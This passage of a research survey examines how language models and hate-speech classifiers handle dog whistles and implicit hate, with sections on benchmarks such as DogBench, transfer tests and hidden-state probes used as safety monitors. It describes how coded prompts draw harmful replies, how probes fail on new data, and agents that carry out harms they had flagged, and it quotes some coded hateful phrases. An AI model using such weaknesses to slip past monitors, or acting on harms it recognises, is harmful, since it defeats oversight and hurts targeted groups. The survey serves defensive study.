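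In most of the remaining errors, someone referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that the Muslim world feared an American "war against Islam". GPT-4 counted her use of "terrorist" as a dog whistle, although she was criticising the association between Muslims and terrorism. A control that made this mistake would flag people who criticise a coded meaning along with people who use it. The check covered only passages that GPT-4 had accepted, so it doesn't measure how many coded uses the dataset leaves out.

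A low score on harmful material can reflect a refusal or a safety filter as well as a lack of knowledge. Gemini did best at finding dog whistles without help but did poorly at sorting sentences, partly because its interface blocked answers about words such as "terrorists".

De Kock and colleagues also asked seven models whether individual words belonged to the in-group language of each of the two extremist forums. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. The lower Stormfront score doesn't show that the test was harder, because only 399 of its 3,050 words were in-group words, compared with 1,401 of 3,050 for Incels. Answering "yes" to every word would have given an F1 of about 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront, so Llama improved on that strategy much more on Stormfront. Recurring word parts helped Llama on Incels, where its F1 fell to 71.0 when words containing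 them were removed. Adding example posts usually made models answer "yes" more often, which raised recall and lowered precision.

Unlike these models, many classifiers give only a score. Mendelsohn and colleagues inserted a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle into 237 hateful sentence templates. They scored the 7,665 sentences with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google. Sentences with dog whistles got lower toxicity scores than those with ordinary names, although the rest of the sentence was just as hostile. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary names, perhaps because the classifier didn't connect some slurs with any group.

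*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, January 2026) presents a benchmark of codes that hide complaints instead of hate. It contains 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of them with coded language. Most of the codes play on sound. The one in the title literally means "newspaper eat" but sounds like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly. Coded reviews are rare, and the researchers found only 19 among the first 5,391 they read. They found the rest mostly by searching for known codes, so the collection probably contains few new ones.

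Wan and colleagues asked five models to detect coded reviews, with a definition and examples in the prompt, and then to predict each review's star rating. They repeated the rating task with each code replaced by its real meaning, and again with each code replaced by a blank marker. The last three columns below give the mean squared error in stars, so lower is better.

| Model | F1 for detecting codes | Error with code | Error with real meaning | Error with blank |
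|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The three best detectors have similar F1 scores but seem to differ in what they understood. DeepSeek did as well with the code as with its real meaning, and much worse when the code was replaced with a blank, so it probably decoded most of the meaning it needed. GPT-5-mini could often tell that a review contained a code, but it did about as badly with the code as with a blank, so it apparently got little meaning from it. The two small models did better with a blank than with the code, which suggests that the words' literal meaning misled them. A probe on their hidden states could therefore pick up the wrong sentiment.

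Firoozfar and colleagues gave 800 of these reviews to newer models. GPT-5.4 classified 58.3% correctly, Sonnet 4.6 71.9% and DeepSeek V4 54.9%. Calling every review uncoded would have scored 51%. When they added their descriptions of coding mechanisms to the prompt, the scores rose to 70.0%, 80.7% and 62.9%. The low starting scores may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a code. The most common code in the collection, for example, just replaces an everyday character with a similar-sounding one to seem cute.

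Their English results are closer to the case of dog whistles, because some posts used an existing word or sign with a new, agreed meaning. GPT-5.4, a fairly recent model, recognised 56% of these posts as coded without the descriptions and 71% with them.

### What models write when a prompt contains a code

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, tested how models respond to codes. Their benchmark, DogBench, uses 50 prompt templates with a gap for a term. The templates ask for text such as a speech, an editorial, a joke or a short story, and may ask the model to support the term, oppose it or do neither. Filling the gaps with 223 dog whistles from the Mendelsohn glossary gives 11,150 prompts. For comparison, the researchers filled the same templates with 118 openly abusive terms, which gives another 5,900 prompts.

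The experiment covered eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, along with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged the replies. Averaged over the ten models, as in the table, 16.70% of replies to the dog whistle prompts were harmful, compared with 3.83% of replies to the openly toxic ones. Every model gave harmful replies more often to the dog whistle prompts. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest rates, at 24.59% for dog whistle prompts and 7.90% for openly toxic ones, while GPT-4.1 had 15.17% and 2.06%.

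| Framing of the prompt | Harmful replies, dog whistle prompts | Harmful replies, openly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Role play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |
| Supports the term | 21.25% | 4.12% |
| Neutral | 15.29% | 3.88% |
| Opposes the term | 13.50% | 3.41% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety-trained models mostly respond to explicit signals and so miss implied harm. That is plausible, but the fourfold difference is weak evidence for it because the judge used different rules for the two kinds of prompt.

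For dog whistle prompts, the judge received the term's covert meaning and could mark a reply as implicitly harmful if it justified or normalised attitudes that signalled exclusion when read with that meaning. For toxic prompts, it received no covert meaning and had no category for implied harm, although its instructions did count justifying or normalising harmful attitudes. Of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to dog whistle prompts, 16.45% were implicitly harmful and 0.33% explicitly harmful, while 5.80% of its replies to toxic prompts were harmful. Counting only explicit harm for dog whistles would reverse the comparison, making those prompts look much safer than the toxic ones. That would also be unfair, since some of the 5.80% may involve justification without open abuse. Judging every reply by the same rules would be a better test.

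DogBench's choice of terms adds to the problem, because its list includes "school choice", "property rights" and "affirmative action", which people commonly use in their ordinary senses. A model asked for an editorial in favour of school choice may write a normal policy article, and a judge given the covert meaning may call it harmful. The prompt names no speaker or audience that would make the covert sense more likely. A request to write in favour of a slur is much harder to read innocently, so it makes sense for models to refuse it more often.

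For some terms, the supporting and opposing labels are also reversed. Someone who uses "affirmative action" as a racist code is usually against it, so prompting the model to oppose it encourages the coded message. This may be one reason the opposing templates still produced harmful replies 13.50% of the time.

Judging by the reported percentages, the test also seems smaller than the benchmark's size implies. The only neutral template in the opinion group has a harmful reply rate of 0%, 2.78% or 5.56% for every model. Those rates correspond to 0, 1 and 2 out of 36, and 223 terms couldn't produce the nonzero ones. The other rates are also consistent with 36 dog whistles and 35 toxic terms. The results therefore appear to come from about 1,800 dog whistle prompts and 1,750 toxic ones.

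The judge seems reasonably consistent with people, who agreed with it on 92.6% of 500 replies. But the judge and the people could agree on how to apply a rule that is itself wrong. The 7.4% disagreement is nearly twice the rate of harmful replies to toxic prompts, so errors could matter a lot when measuring that rate. How far to trust such judges is a general problem in testing controls.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that larger models can do worse because they understand the codes better. Their evidence is two pairs of models. Llama-3.1's rate of harmful replies to dog whistle prompts rose from 16.78% with 8 billion parameters to 19.75% with 70 billion, and Qwen2.5's rose from 15.09% with 32 billion to 15.99% with 72 billion. With about 1,800 prompts per model, chance could easily produce the Qwen difference. When the researchers reran the smaller Llama with less random word choice, its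 rates for the four kinds of request also moved by about one or two points.

The Llama difference is larger, but it could have causes other than understanding. The larger model might refuse less often, or write more persuasively in favour of whatever the user names. Testing the explanation would require finding out which codes each model knows, then comparing its replies for known and unknown ones. DogBench's neutral opinion template is suitable for finding this out because it asks for the term's implicit meaning, but the judge scored those replies for harm, not for whether the meaning was correct.

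Checking whether a model knows the codes matters because a model that doesn't could look safe on DogBench. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with translated prompts. It asked models to summarise the harmful goal of a request, separately from testing how they responded to it. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four languages with less training data. The paper's judge labelled both refusals and replies that misunderstood the request as harmless.

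DogBench measures only finished replies, so it can't show whether a probe on hidden states would have caught the codes or whether steering would have changed what the models wrote. A model could write a harmful reply whether or not its hidden states represented the covert meaning.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

Research on other kinds of harm shows that models sometimes carry out tasks they have said should be stopped. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents, which are models that operate a computer for a user, on tasks whose harm depended on facts from different screens. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart. When models could reason before answering, they said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. But when they acted on the same pages, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. They had said to stop for 81% to 89% of the harms they carried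 out.

Agents were also more likely to say to stop when the decisive fact about the person involved was on the page in front of them. They did so on 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, compared with 2% to 14% when they had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. Coded language often presents the same difficulty, since the fact that reveals its meaning may be in an earlier post or a user's profile.

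How often models correctly identify a harm and still give guidance depends on the subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the share of cases in which this happened ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. A model's record on one kind of harm is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a hateful code it recognises.

Controls on hidden states might be able to exploit this gap, since a probe could pick up information that the model has but doesn't use. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a linear probe on hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed medical cases written by physicians. The probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting the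 two figures isn't meaningful because AUC measures ranking across all thresholds and 45.1% is recall at a single operating point. The probe also learned from labelled hazards, so its success doesn't show that the model itself had recognised the danger. The researchers also tried to correct the model's errors by intervening inside it, but their methods failed.

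## Classifiers trained on open hate and tested on implicit hate

Most labelled hate speech datasets consist largely of open hate, which is easier to find and easier for annotators to agree on. A classifier trained on such a dataset could still detect some implicit hate if it had learned a feature that open and implicit hate share, such as hostility towards a group. If it had learned only slurs and insults, it would miss hateful posts that contain neither.

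In a transfer test, researchers train a classifier on open hate, test it on implicit hate, and compare its score with that of a classifier trained on implicit hate. Many also train on implicit hate and test on open hate.

### The datasets and their labels

Three datasets often appear in these tests alongside the Implicit Hate Corpus:

- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contains social media posts with notes on the stereotypes they imply.
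- HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, with the targeted group and the words that led annotators to their decision.
- OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, contains tweets labelled for insults and other offensive language.

All three datasets mix open and implicit hate, although researchers usually treat SBIC as implicit hate and the other two as open hate. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) use a "hate" label for SBIC that covers offensive, openly hateful and implicitly hateful posts. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) found that 20.8% of HateXplain's harmful posts contained no terms from a list of 1,800 offensive terms. A few of those posts may contain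 slurs missing from the list, but a classifier trained on HateXplain has probably seen some implicit hate.

Scores also fall when a classifier is trained on one implicit hate dataset and tested on another. Muhamad and Sari used the Implicit Hate Corpus to train BERT, a small Google model that many classifiers build on. Its macro-F1 was 77.7 on that corpus and 56.9 on SBIC. A low score after training on open hate may therefore come from a change of platform, targets or labelling rules as well as from the change to implicit hate.

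### What classifiers learn from open hate

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied hate against East Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained classifiers on comments and tweets from before the pandemic and tested them on two sets of pandemic tweets. By their count, 85% of the hateful tweets in one set were openly abusive, compared with 8% in a sample from the other. Many of the implicitly hateful tweets used hostile new names for the virus. The table gives AUC.

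| Training data | Mostly implicit test set | Mostly open test set |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, open abuse only | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments, all abuse | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| The mostly open pandemic set | 0.86 | not tested |
| The mostly implicit pandemic set | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The classifier trained only on open abuse ranked the mostly implicit tweets little better than chance. Implicitness wasn't the only reason, because a classifier trained on the mostly open pandemic set, which has just 2,319 tweets, reached 0.86 on the mostly implicit set (fourth row). Open hate can evidently be useful training data for implicit hate about the same events. Shared vocabulary may explain some of that success, since half of the 100 most frequent words in the two sets' hateful tweets were the same, including several names for the virus.

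Nejadgholi and colleagues also tested how moving the classifiers' hidden states in different directions affected their abuse scores. They averaged the hidden states of five example tweets to get a direction, such as one for open anti-Asian abuse. Then they took 2,000 random tweets and calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise each tweet's abuse score. They repeated this with 1,000 random choices of the five examples. For the classifier trained on all the Wikipedia comments, a step towards open anti-Asian abuse raised the score of 96% of tweets on average. A step towards implicit abuse, using examples from the mostly implicit set, raised the score of almost none.

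This is consistent with a direction that misses implicit hate, but the measure is imperfect. The classifier trained on the mostly open pandemic tweets also showed no statistically reliable response to implicit abuse, although it had ranked those tweets with an AUC of 0.86.

Almohaimeed and colleagues trained BERT on four general collections of harmful posts and tested it on equal numbers of implicitly hateful and other tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus. They report recall and F1, but the F1 figures appear to be accuracy. In one test, recall was 0.016, so macro-F1 must be below 0.36, but the reported F1 is 0.502. Treating the figures as accuracy gives the false positive rates in the last column.

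| Training data | Harmful training posts with no listed offensive term | Implicit hate flagged | Other tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 71.7% | 6% | 4% |
| Founta | 36.2% | 46% | 29% |
| HateXplain | 20.8% | 70% | 46% |
| Davidson | 14.0% | 60% | 47% |

The classifier trained on HateXplain did best, but it still flagged nearly half of the other tweets. Having a large share of training posts without offensive words didn't help by itself. Waseem has by far the largest share, and the classifier trained on it missed almost all the implicit hate.

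Almohaimeed and colleagues argue that recall is the fairer measure in this test, because datasets of implicit hate count open hate as a negative, and a classifier trained on all kinds of harmful speech loses precision when it flags open hate. This is probably why the HateXplain classifier flagged 44% of the implicit hate and 52% of the other posts in a dataset called THOS_IH. But in the Implicit Hate Corpus, open hate makes up less than a tenth of the tweets that aren't implicit hate, so most of the false alarms there must be harmless tweets.

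A classifier can also raise its recall simply by flagging more of everything. The researchers relabelled some of HateXplain's training posts and added implicit paraphrases, which raised recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus from 70% to 82%. But the false positive rate, calculated as in the table, rose from 46% to 62%, so the classifier had become less selective.

Training on implicit hate from another dataset did not clearly improve detection. On implicit posts from OLID, BERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus flagged 66% of the implicit hate and about 55% of the other posts. BERT trained on HateXplain flagged 58% and 46%, respectively. Each model was only about 12 percentage points more likely to flag implicit hate than the other posts.

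### Averaging hidden states

If a classifier fails on implicit hate, its hidden states may still contain the information it needs. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested a way to use that information without further training. They average the hidden states of labelled examples at one layer, which gives a prototype μ_c for each class c. A new text x gets the label of the prototype with the higher cosine similarity:

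s_c(x) = (h(x) · μ_c) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖μ_c‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since ‖h(x)‖ is the same for both classes, only the difference between the two scaled averages affects the label. The method is therefore almost the same as scoring texts along the mean difference, but it first scales both averages to length one and fixes the threshold at zero.

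The researchers fine-tuned BERT and OPT-125M, a similarly small Meta model, on each of the four datasets. Then they built prototypes from 500 examples of each class in the dataset they wanted to classify. The table gives BERT's macro-F1, first from the fine-tuned classifier's output and then from the prototypes.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Own output | Prototypes from the test dataset's training data |
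|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Implicit Hate Corpus | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| HateXplain | SBIC | 43.4 | 71.4 |
| OLID | Implicit Hate Corpus | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| OLID | SBIC | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | HateXplain | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | OLID | 51.0 | 60.8 |
| SBIC | HateXplain | 50.6 | 67.3 |
| SBIC | OLID | 69.5 | 72.8 |

Prototypes helped in seven of the eight cases, but they added little on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where BERT reached 73.8 after fine-tuning on the corpus itself. The jump from 43.4 to 71.4 on SBIC may come partly from a better threshold. The classifier trained on HateXplain got only 44% of SBIC posts right, and prototypes from SBIC move the boundary to suit SBIC's labels even if the hidden states separate the classes no better. AUC would have helped to distinguish a better threshold from better separation of the classes.

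Fifty examples per class worked nearly as well as 500. For two of the dataset pairs, F1 was about 55 with five examples per class and levelled off at 70 to 75 with between 50 and 200 examples. This makes prototypes attractive when a new kind of hate appears and few labelled examples of it exist. But the hidden states came from models that the researchers had already fine-tuned on thousands of labelled posts, so the figure of 50 understates how much labelling the method needed.

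They also tried safety moderation models without fine-tuning them on hate. One was Meta's smallest Llama Guard 3 model, which has one billion parameters and classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Its prototypes apparently came from each dataset's own training examples, as before. The table gives macro-F1.

| Dataset | Llama Guard's own output | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 64.03 | 67.59 |
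| OLID | 46.36 | 60.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 52.66 | 62.27 |
| SBIC | 52.14 | 70.33 |

These results are the closest to a test of a probe on a general model, and they suggest that Llama Guard's hidden states contain more information about hate than its verdicts do. But the gain isn't specific to implicit hate, since it was larger on OLID than on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Much of it may come from learning each dataset's definition of hateful, which differs from Llama Guard's definition of unsafe.

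Classifiers also do worse on some types of hate than their average scores suggest. Proskurina and colleagues used prototypes from the Implicit Hate Corpus to classify its types of hate. Accuracy was lowest for incitement, between 40% and 58% for models fine-tuned on any other dataset. Many of the missed examples were appeals to solidarity, such as "White Alabama is counting on you", which contains no insult and doesn't mention a target.

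#### Why the prototypes don't show transfer to new kinds of hate

The experiments so far used prototypes from the same dataset as the test posts. Proskurina and colleagues also built prototypes from other datasets, which often worked nearly as well. A model fine-tuned on OLID kept 95% to 100% of its macro-F1 on OLID when the prototypes came from another dataset. But fine-tuning had already separated OLID's offensive and harmless tweets in the hidden states, so the new prototypes only had to fall on the correct sides of that gap.

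Each experiment with prototypes therefore used labelled examples from the target dataset, either to build the prototypes or to fine-tune the model. A moderator facing an unfamiliar code would have no such examples. The "own output" column in the table of BERT results is closer to that situation, because those classifiers had no labelled examples from the test dataset. The two trained on open hate scored 58.2 and 56.3 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where a coin flip would score about 49.

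#### Which layers represent implicit hate

Prototypes can also measure how much processing a text needs. Proskurina and colleagues compared each text with the prototypes at every layer and stopped once the difference between the two similarities reached a threshold, which they set to save about a fifth of the computation. In the 12-layer OPT model, most SBIC posts continued to layers 9 to 12, while many HateXplain posts stopped earlier. The researchers conclude that implicit hate requires later layers. The table gives the average layer at which the models stopped.

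| Model | HateXplain | OLID | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.75 | 10.71 | 10.50 | 10.48 |
| OPT | 9.47 | 8.85 | 8.53 | 10.15 |

The conclusion holds when SBIC is compared with HateXplain, but not in general. OPT stopped earliest on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and BERT stopped latest on OLID, which is mostly open offence. Each dataset also had its own threshold, so the averages are hard to compare. Someone building a probe for implicit hate would do better to test several layers than to assume a late one is best.

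### Separating motive from style

In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) present CADET, a system meant to make a classifier ignore the difference between open and implicit hate. They assume that a post depends on the writer's motive, the target, the style (open or implicit) and the setting, mainly the platform. The platform influences the other three, which can mislead a classifier. For example, if users of a strictly moderated forum mostly attack one group in guarded language, a classifier may learn to treat any guarded mention of that group as hate.

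CADET starts with a hidden state from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Small networks split it into four parts, one for each factor, and only the motive part goes to the hate classifier. Training adds several penalties, one of which keeps the four parts at right angles to each other. Another discourages the motive, target and style parts from containing information about the platform. For a third, training flips the style part between open and implicit and penalises any change in the hate score. This trains CADET on the style missing from its data without anyone writing hateful text.

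According to the paper's formulas, this third penalty would always be zero, because the flip leaves the motive part unchanged and the classifier uses only that part. The actual system presumably does more than the formulas describe, since removing the penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test. But removing it together with six other penalties lowered F1 only to 0.89, so it's hard to tell what any single part contributes.

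#### Why some of the comparison scores mislead

Zhao and colleagues split each of four datasets into open and implicit hate, then trained classifiers on one kind and tested them on the other. They split the DynaHate dataset by whether a post contained slurs or similar epithets, so its "implicit" posts may include plainly hostile ones. The table shows results for training on open hate and testing on implicit hate. The second column is the share of posts that would be hateful in a test set containing all of a dataset's implicit hate and all its harmless posts.

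| Dataset | Expected share of hateful posts | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 | CADET F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 39% | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| DynaHate | 49% | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| IsHate | 6% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

On AbuseEval, BERT caught all the implicit hate, but only 14% of the posts it flagged were hateful. That is also the expected share of hateful posts in the test set, so BERT must have flagged nearly everything. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, its precision was slightly below the expected share, and flagging 87% of the posts at random would have given about the same result.

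The same behaviour probably explains BERT's much higher F1 on IsHate. Four standard models had a recall of 0.99 or 1.00 on it and a precision of about 0.70, as they would if they flagged nearly everything in a test set that was about 70% hateful. Flagging every post in such a test set would give an F1 of 0.82. If the test set were only 6% hateful, like the dataset, the same scores would mean that BERT was very good, so the F1 can't be interpreted without knowing the share of hateful posts in the test set.

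The paper reports its scores as macro-F1, but BERT's scores must be F1 for the hateful class alone. A detector that flagged every post in AbuseEval would have a macro-F1 of about 0.12, because its F1 for harmless posts would be zero.

The results for two of the comparison models are even less informative. Llama Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 between 0.00 and 0.05, but Meta built it to detect prompt attacks (texts that try to override a model's instructions), so there's no reason to expect it to flag hate. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, had exactly the same precision, recall and F1 on implicit hate as on open hate for three of the four datasets, so some of those figures are almost certainly wrong.

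BERT's errors changed when it was trained on implicit hate and tested on open hate. On IsHate and AbuseEval, its precision was 0.98 or higher, but it missed more than half of the open hate. CADET's F1 was above 0.90 on both. On the Implicit Hate Corpus and DynaHate, CADET scored 0.81 and 0.91, only slightly above BERT's 0.79 and 0.90. CADET's advantage is therefore mostly in transfer from open to implicit hate. Even there, the training and test posts came from the same dataset, so the tests didn't include new platforms or labelling rules.

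#### Rewriting open hate as implicit hate

Comparing different posts can't show whether style alone causes the errors, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 openly hateful tweets as implicit ones with the same target and message. They kept the 375 rewrites that people judged faithful, then tested classifiers trained only on open hate. CADET had a macro-F1 of 0.76, while four other hate detectors scored between 0.55 and 0.68.

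Because the message stayed the same, this is good evidence that the other detectors depended on open abuse, but it is weaker evidence that CADET recognizes implicit hate. The researchers also made harmless rewrites to check whether the models flagged text just because GPT-4 had rewritten it, but they left these out of the score. The test also covers only implicit hate that GPT-4 could write, which excludes any coded language unfamiliar to it.

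*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), a larger test, found a similar weakness. It contains 4,745 machine-written texts that argue for a hostile view of a group in reasonable-sounding language. Hate classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on these texts than on more recognisable hate with the same viewpoint. The recognisable hate included some coded language, so the drop reflects the change from abuse to argument more than the change from open to coded wording.

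### Larger models and transfer between datasets

Another approach is to teach a classifier what implicit posts mean. Muhamad and Sari trained BERT to give each hateful post a hidden state close to that of a plain statement of what the post implies, when the dataset supplied one. With the Implicit Hate Corpus as training data, this method raised macro-F1 from 56.9 to 61.4 on SBIC and from 53.3 to 59.2 on DynaHate.

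Larger models improved more. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The largest, NV-Embed, has seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it in one test, and in another left it fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. The table compares both results with the best earlier macro-F1 that they list.

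| Trained on | Tested on | Best earlier result | NV-Embed, fixed | NV-Embed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit Hate Corpus | 80.58 | 79.83 | 81.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | 67.88 | 72.68 | 76.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | DynaHate | 63.10 | 65.61 | 72.62 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | ToxiGen | 64.49 | 76.57 | 84.84 |
| SBIC | Implicit Hate Corpus | 66.27 | 63.59 | 66.38 |

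The largest gain, 20.35 points, was on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. But Cheremetiev and colleagues had removed the open hate from the Implicit Hate Corpus before training, so the gain shows transfer from one collection of implicit hate to another. It doesn't measure what a classifier can learn from open hate alone. SBIC's training data does include open hate, but training on it barely improved on the earlier result for the Implicit Hate Corpus.

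Size doesn't fully explain the gains. Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, scored 63.44 on ToxiGen after fine-tuning on the Implicit Hate Corpus, lower than the much smaller embedding models. Their training, which pulls texts with related meanings together and pushes others apart, probably helps.

The fixed version is more relevant to controls that read hidden states. A small classifier on NV-Embed's fixed output was 1.4 points worse than fine-tuning when the training and test posts both came from the Implicit Hate Corpus, but 4 to 8 points worse on the other datasets. Testing only on posts from the training corpus would therefore understate the benefit of fine-tuning.

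But fine-tuning didn't supply missing background knowledge. NV-Embed missed a hateful tweet claiming that events were proving the alt-right correct about nationalism, which a reader can recognize as hate only by knowing what the alt-right is.

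## Whether probes on hidden states read words or meaning

The classifiers in the transfer tests were mostly small models retrained to detect hate, whereas a probe leaves the language model unchanged. The model's hidden states may represent what a text means, but a probe can still learn to separate its training examples by vocabulary alone. Most of the evidence on this concerns harmful requests to chatbots, such as requests for help making a weapon, rather than hate.

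### How developers build a harm probe

To train a probe, a developer needs labelled texts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) took its labels from an existing toxicity classifier, counting a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. This saves human effort, but the probe learns to copy the classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier gives dog whistles low scores, as Perspective API did, the probe will probably learn to miss them too.

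The developer must then choose a layer. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept whichever worked best on the training prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on the training prompts.

The developer also chooses whether a probe reads only the last token or averages over several. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a mean-difference probe on descriptions of regulatory cases, such as a company that keeps personal data for too long. The probe's AUC was 0.952 with the last token and 0.853 with an average over all tokens. But when the text ended with the rule instead of the facts of the case, the last-token probe's AUC fell to 0.668.

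*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite order when it tested probes for high-stakes conversations on a new dataset. A probe that averaged over all tokens scored 0.774, and the last-token probes scored about 0.69. The best choice seems to depend on where the evidence appears in the text. A coded word can appear anywhere in a post, so a developer would have to test several types of probe.

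#### A probe that scores text as the model writes it

The operator of a chatbot needs a verdict before the model has finished its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe linear probes that Anthropic developed to stop its models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe computes a linear score, z, at every token. A single odd token can produce a high score, so training averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

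z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one of 16 tokens scores 8 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.44, which is below a threshold of zero. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces this one because it needs less memory.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, although much of a harmful exchange may be harmless. Suppose two replies open with the same sentence and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. With an ordinary loss (the penalty that training minimises), the probe's estimate for the shared opening would move towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the loss at each token by a weight:

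weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s, and τ, which was set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged scores at three points in a reply are −3, −1 and 4, the last gets 99.2% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the 4 is a false alarm, and the same weighting penalises it heavily. Probes trained with both changes let fewer harmful replies through than probes with only one, and probes with neither did worst.

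Both changes suit long technical answers, where signs of harm continue for many tokens, but they could be a poor fit for coded language. A dog whistle may take up only one or two tokens, so averaging could dilute it unless the hidden states of later tokens also reflect its covert meaning. If a training post contains both a slur and a coded term, the slur will probably get nearly all the weight, so the probe will learn little about the coded term.

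#### Setting the threshold

Tsatsos used the default threshold of zero. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, set the threshold at the score that 95% of a sample of harmful requests exceeded. A developer can also choose the share of harmless texts that the probe may flag and set the threshold to match. All of these methods work only if scores on new texts resemble the scores on the texts used to set the threshold.

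### Probes that failed on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, using the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on three new datasets. They had trained the probes on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and harmful examples from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the share of each new dataset flagged by the probes on two of the models.

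| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Across 14 combinations of model and training data, no probe flagged more than 43.4% of AdvBench. Nine of the 14 flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. Setting the threshold too high would lower both shares but wouldn't normally reverse their order.

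The form of the requests may explain the reversal. ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, contains questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate the two by telling questions from instructions. It would then classify the harmful requests in AdvBench as harmless, because they are also instructions, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Probes on the first layer, where a token's hidden state reflects little of its context, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data, which fits this explanation.

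#### Three studies of what the probes used

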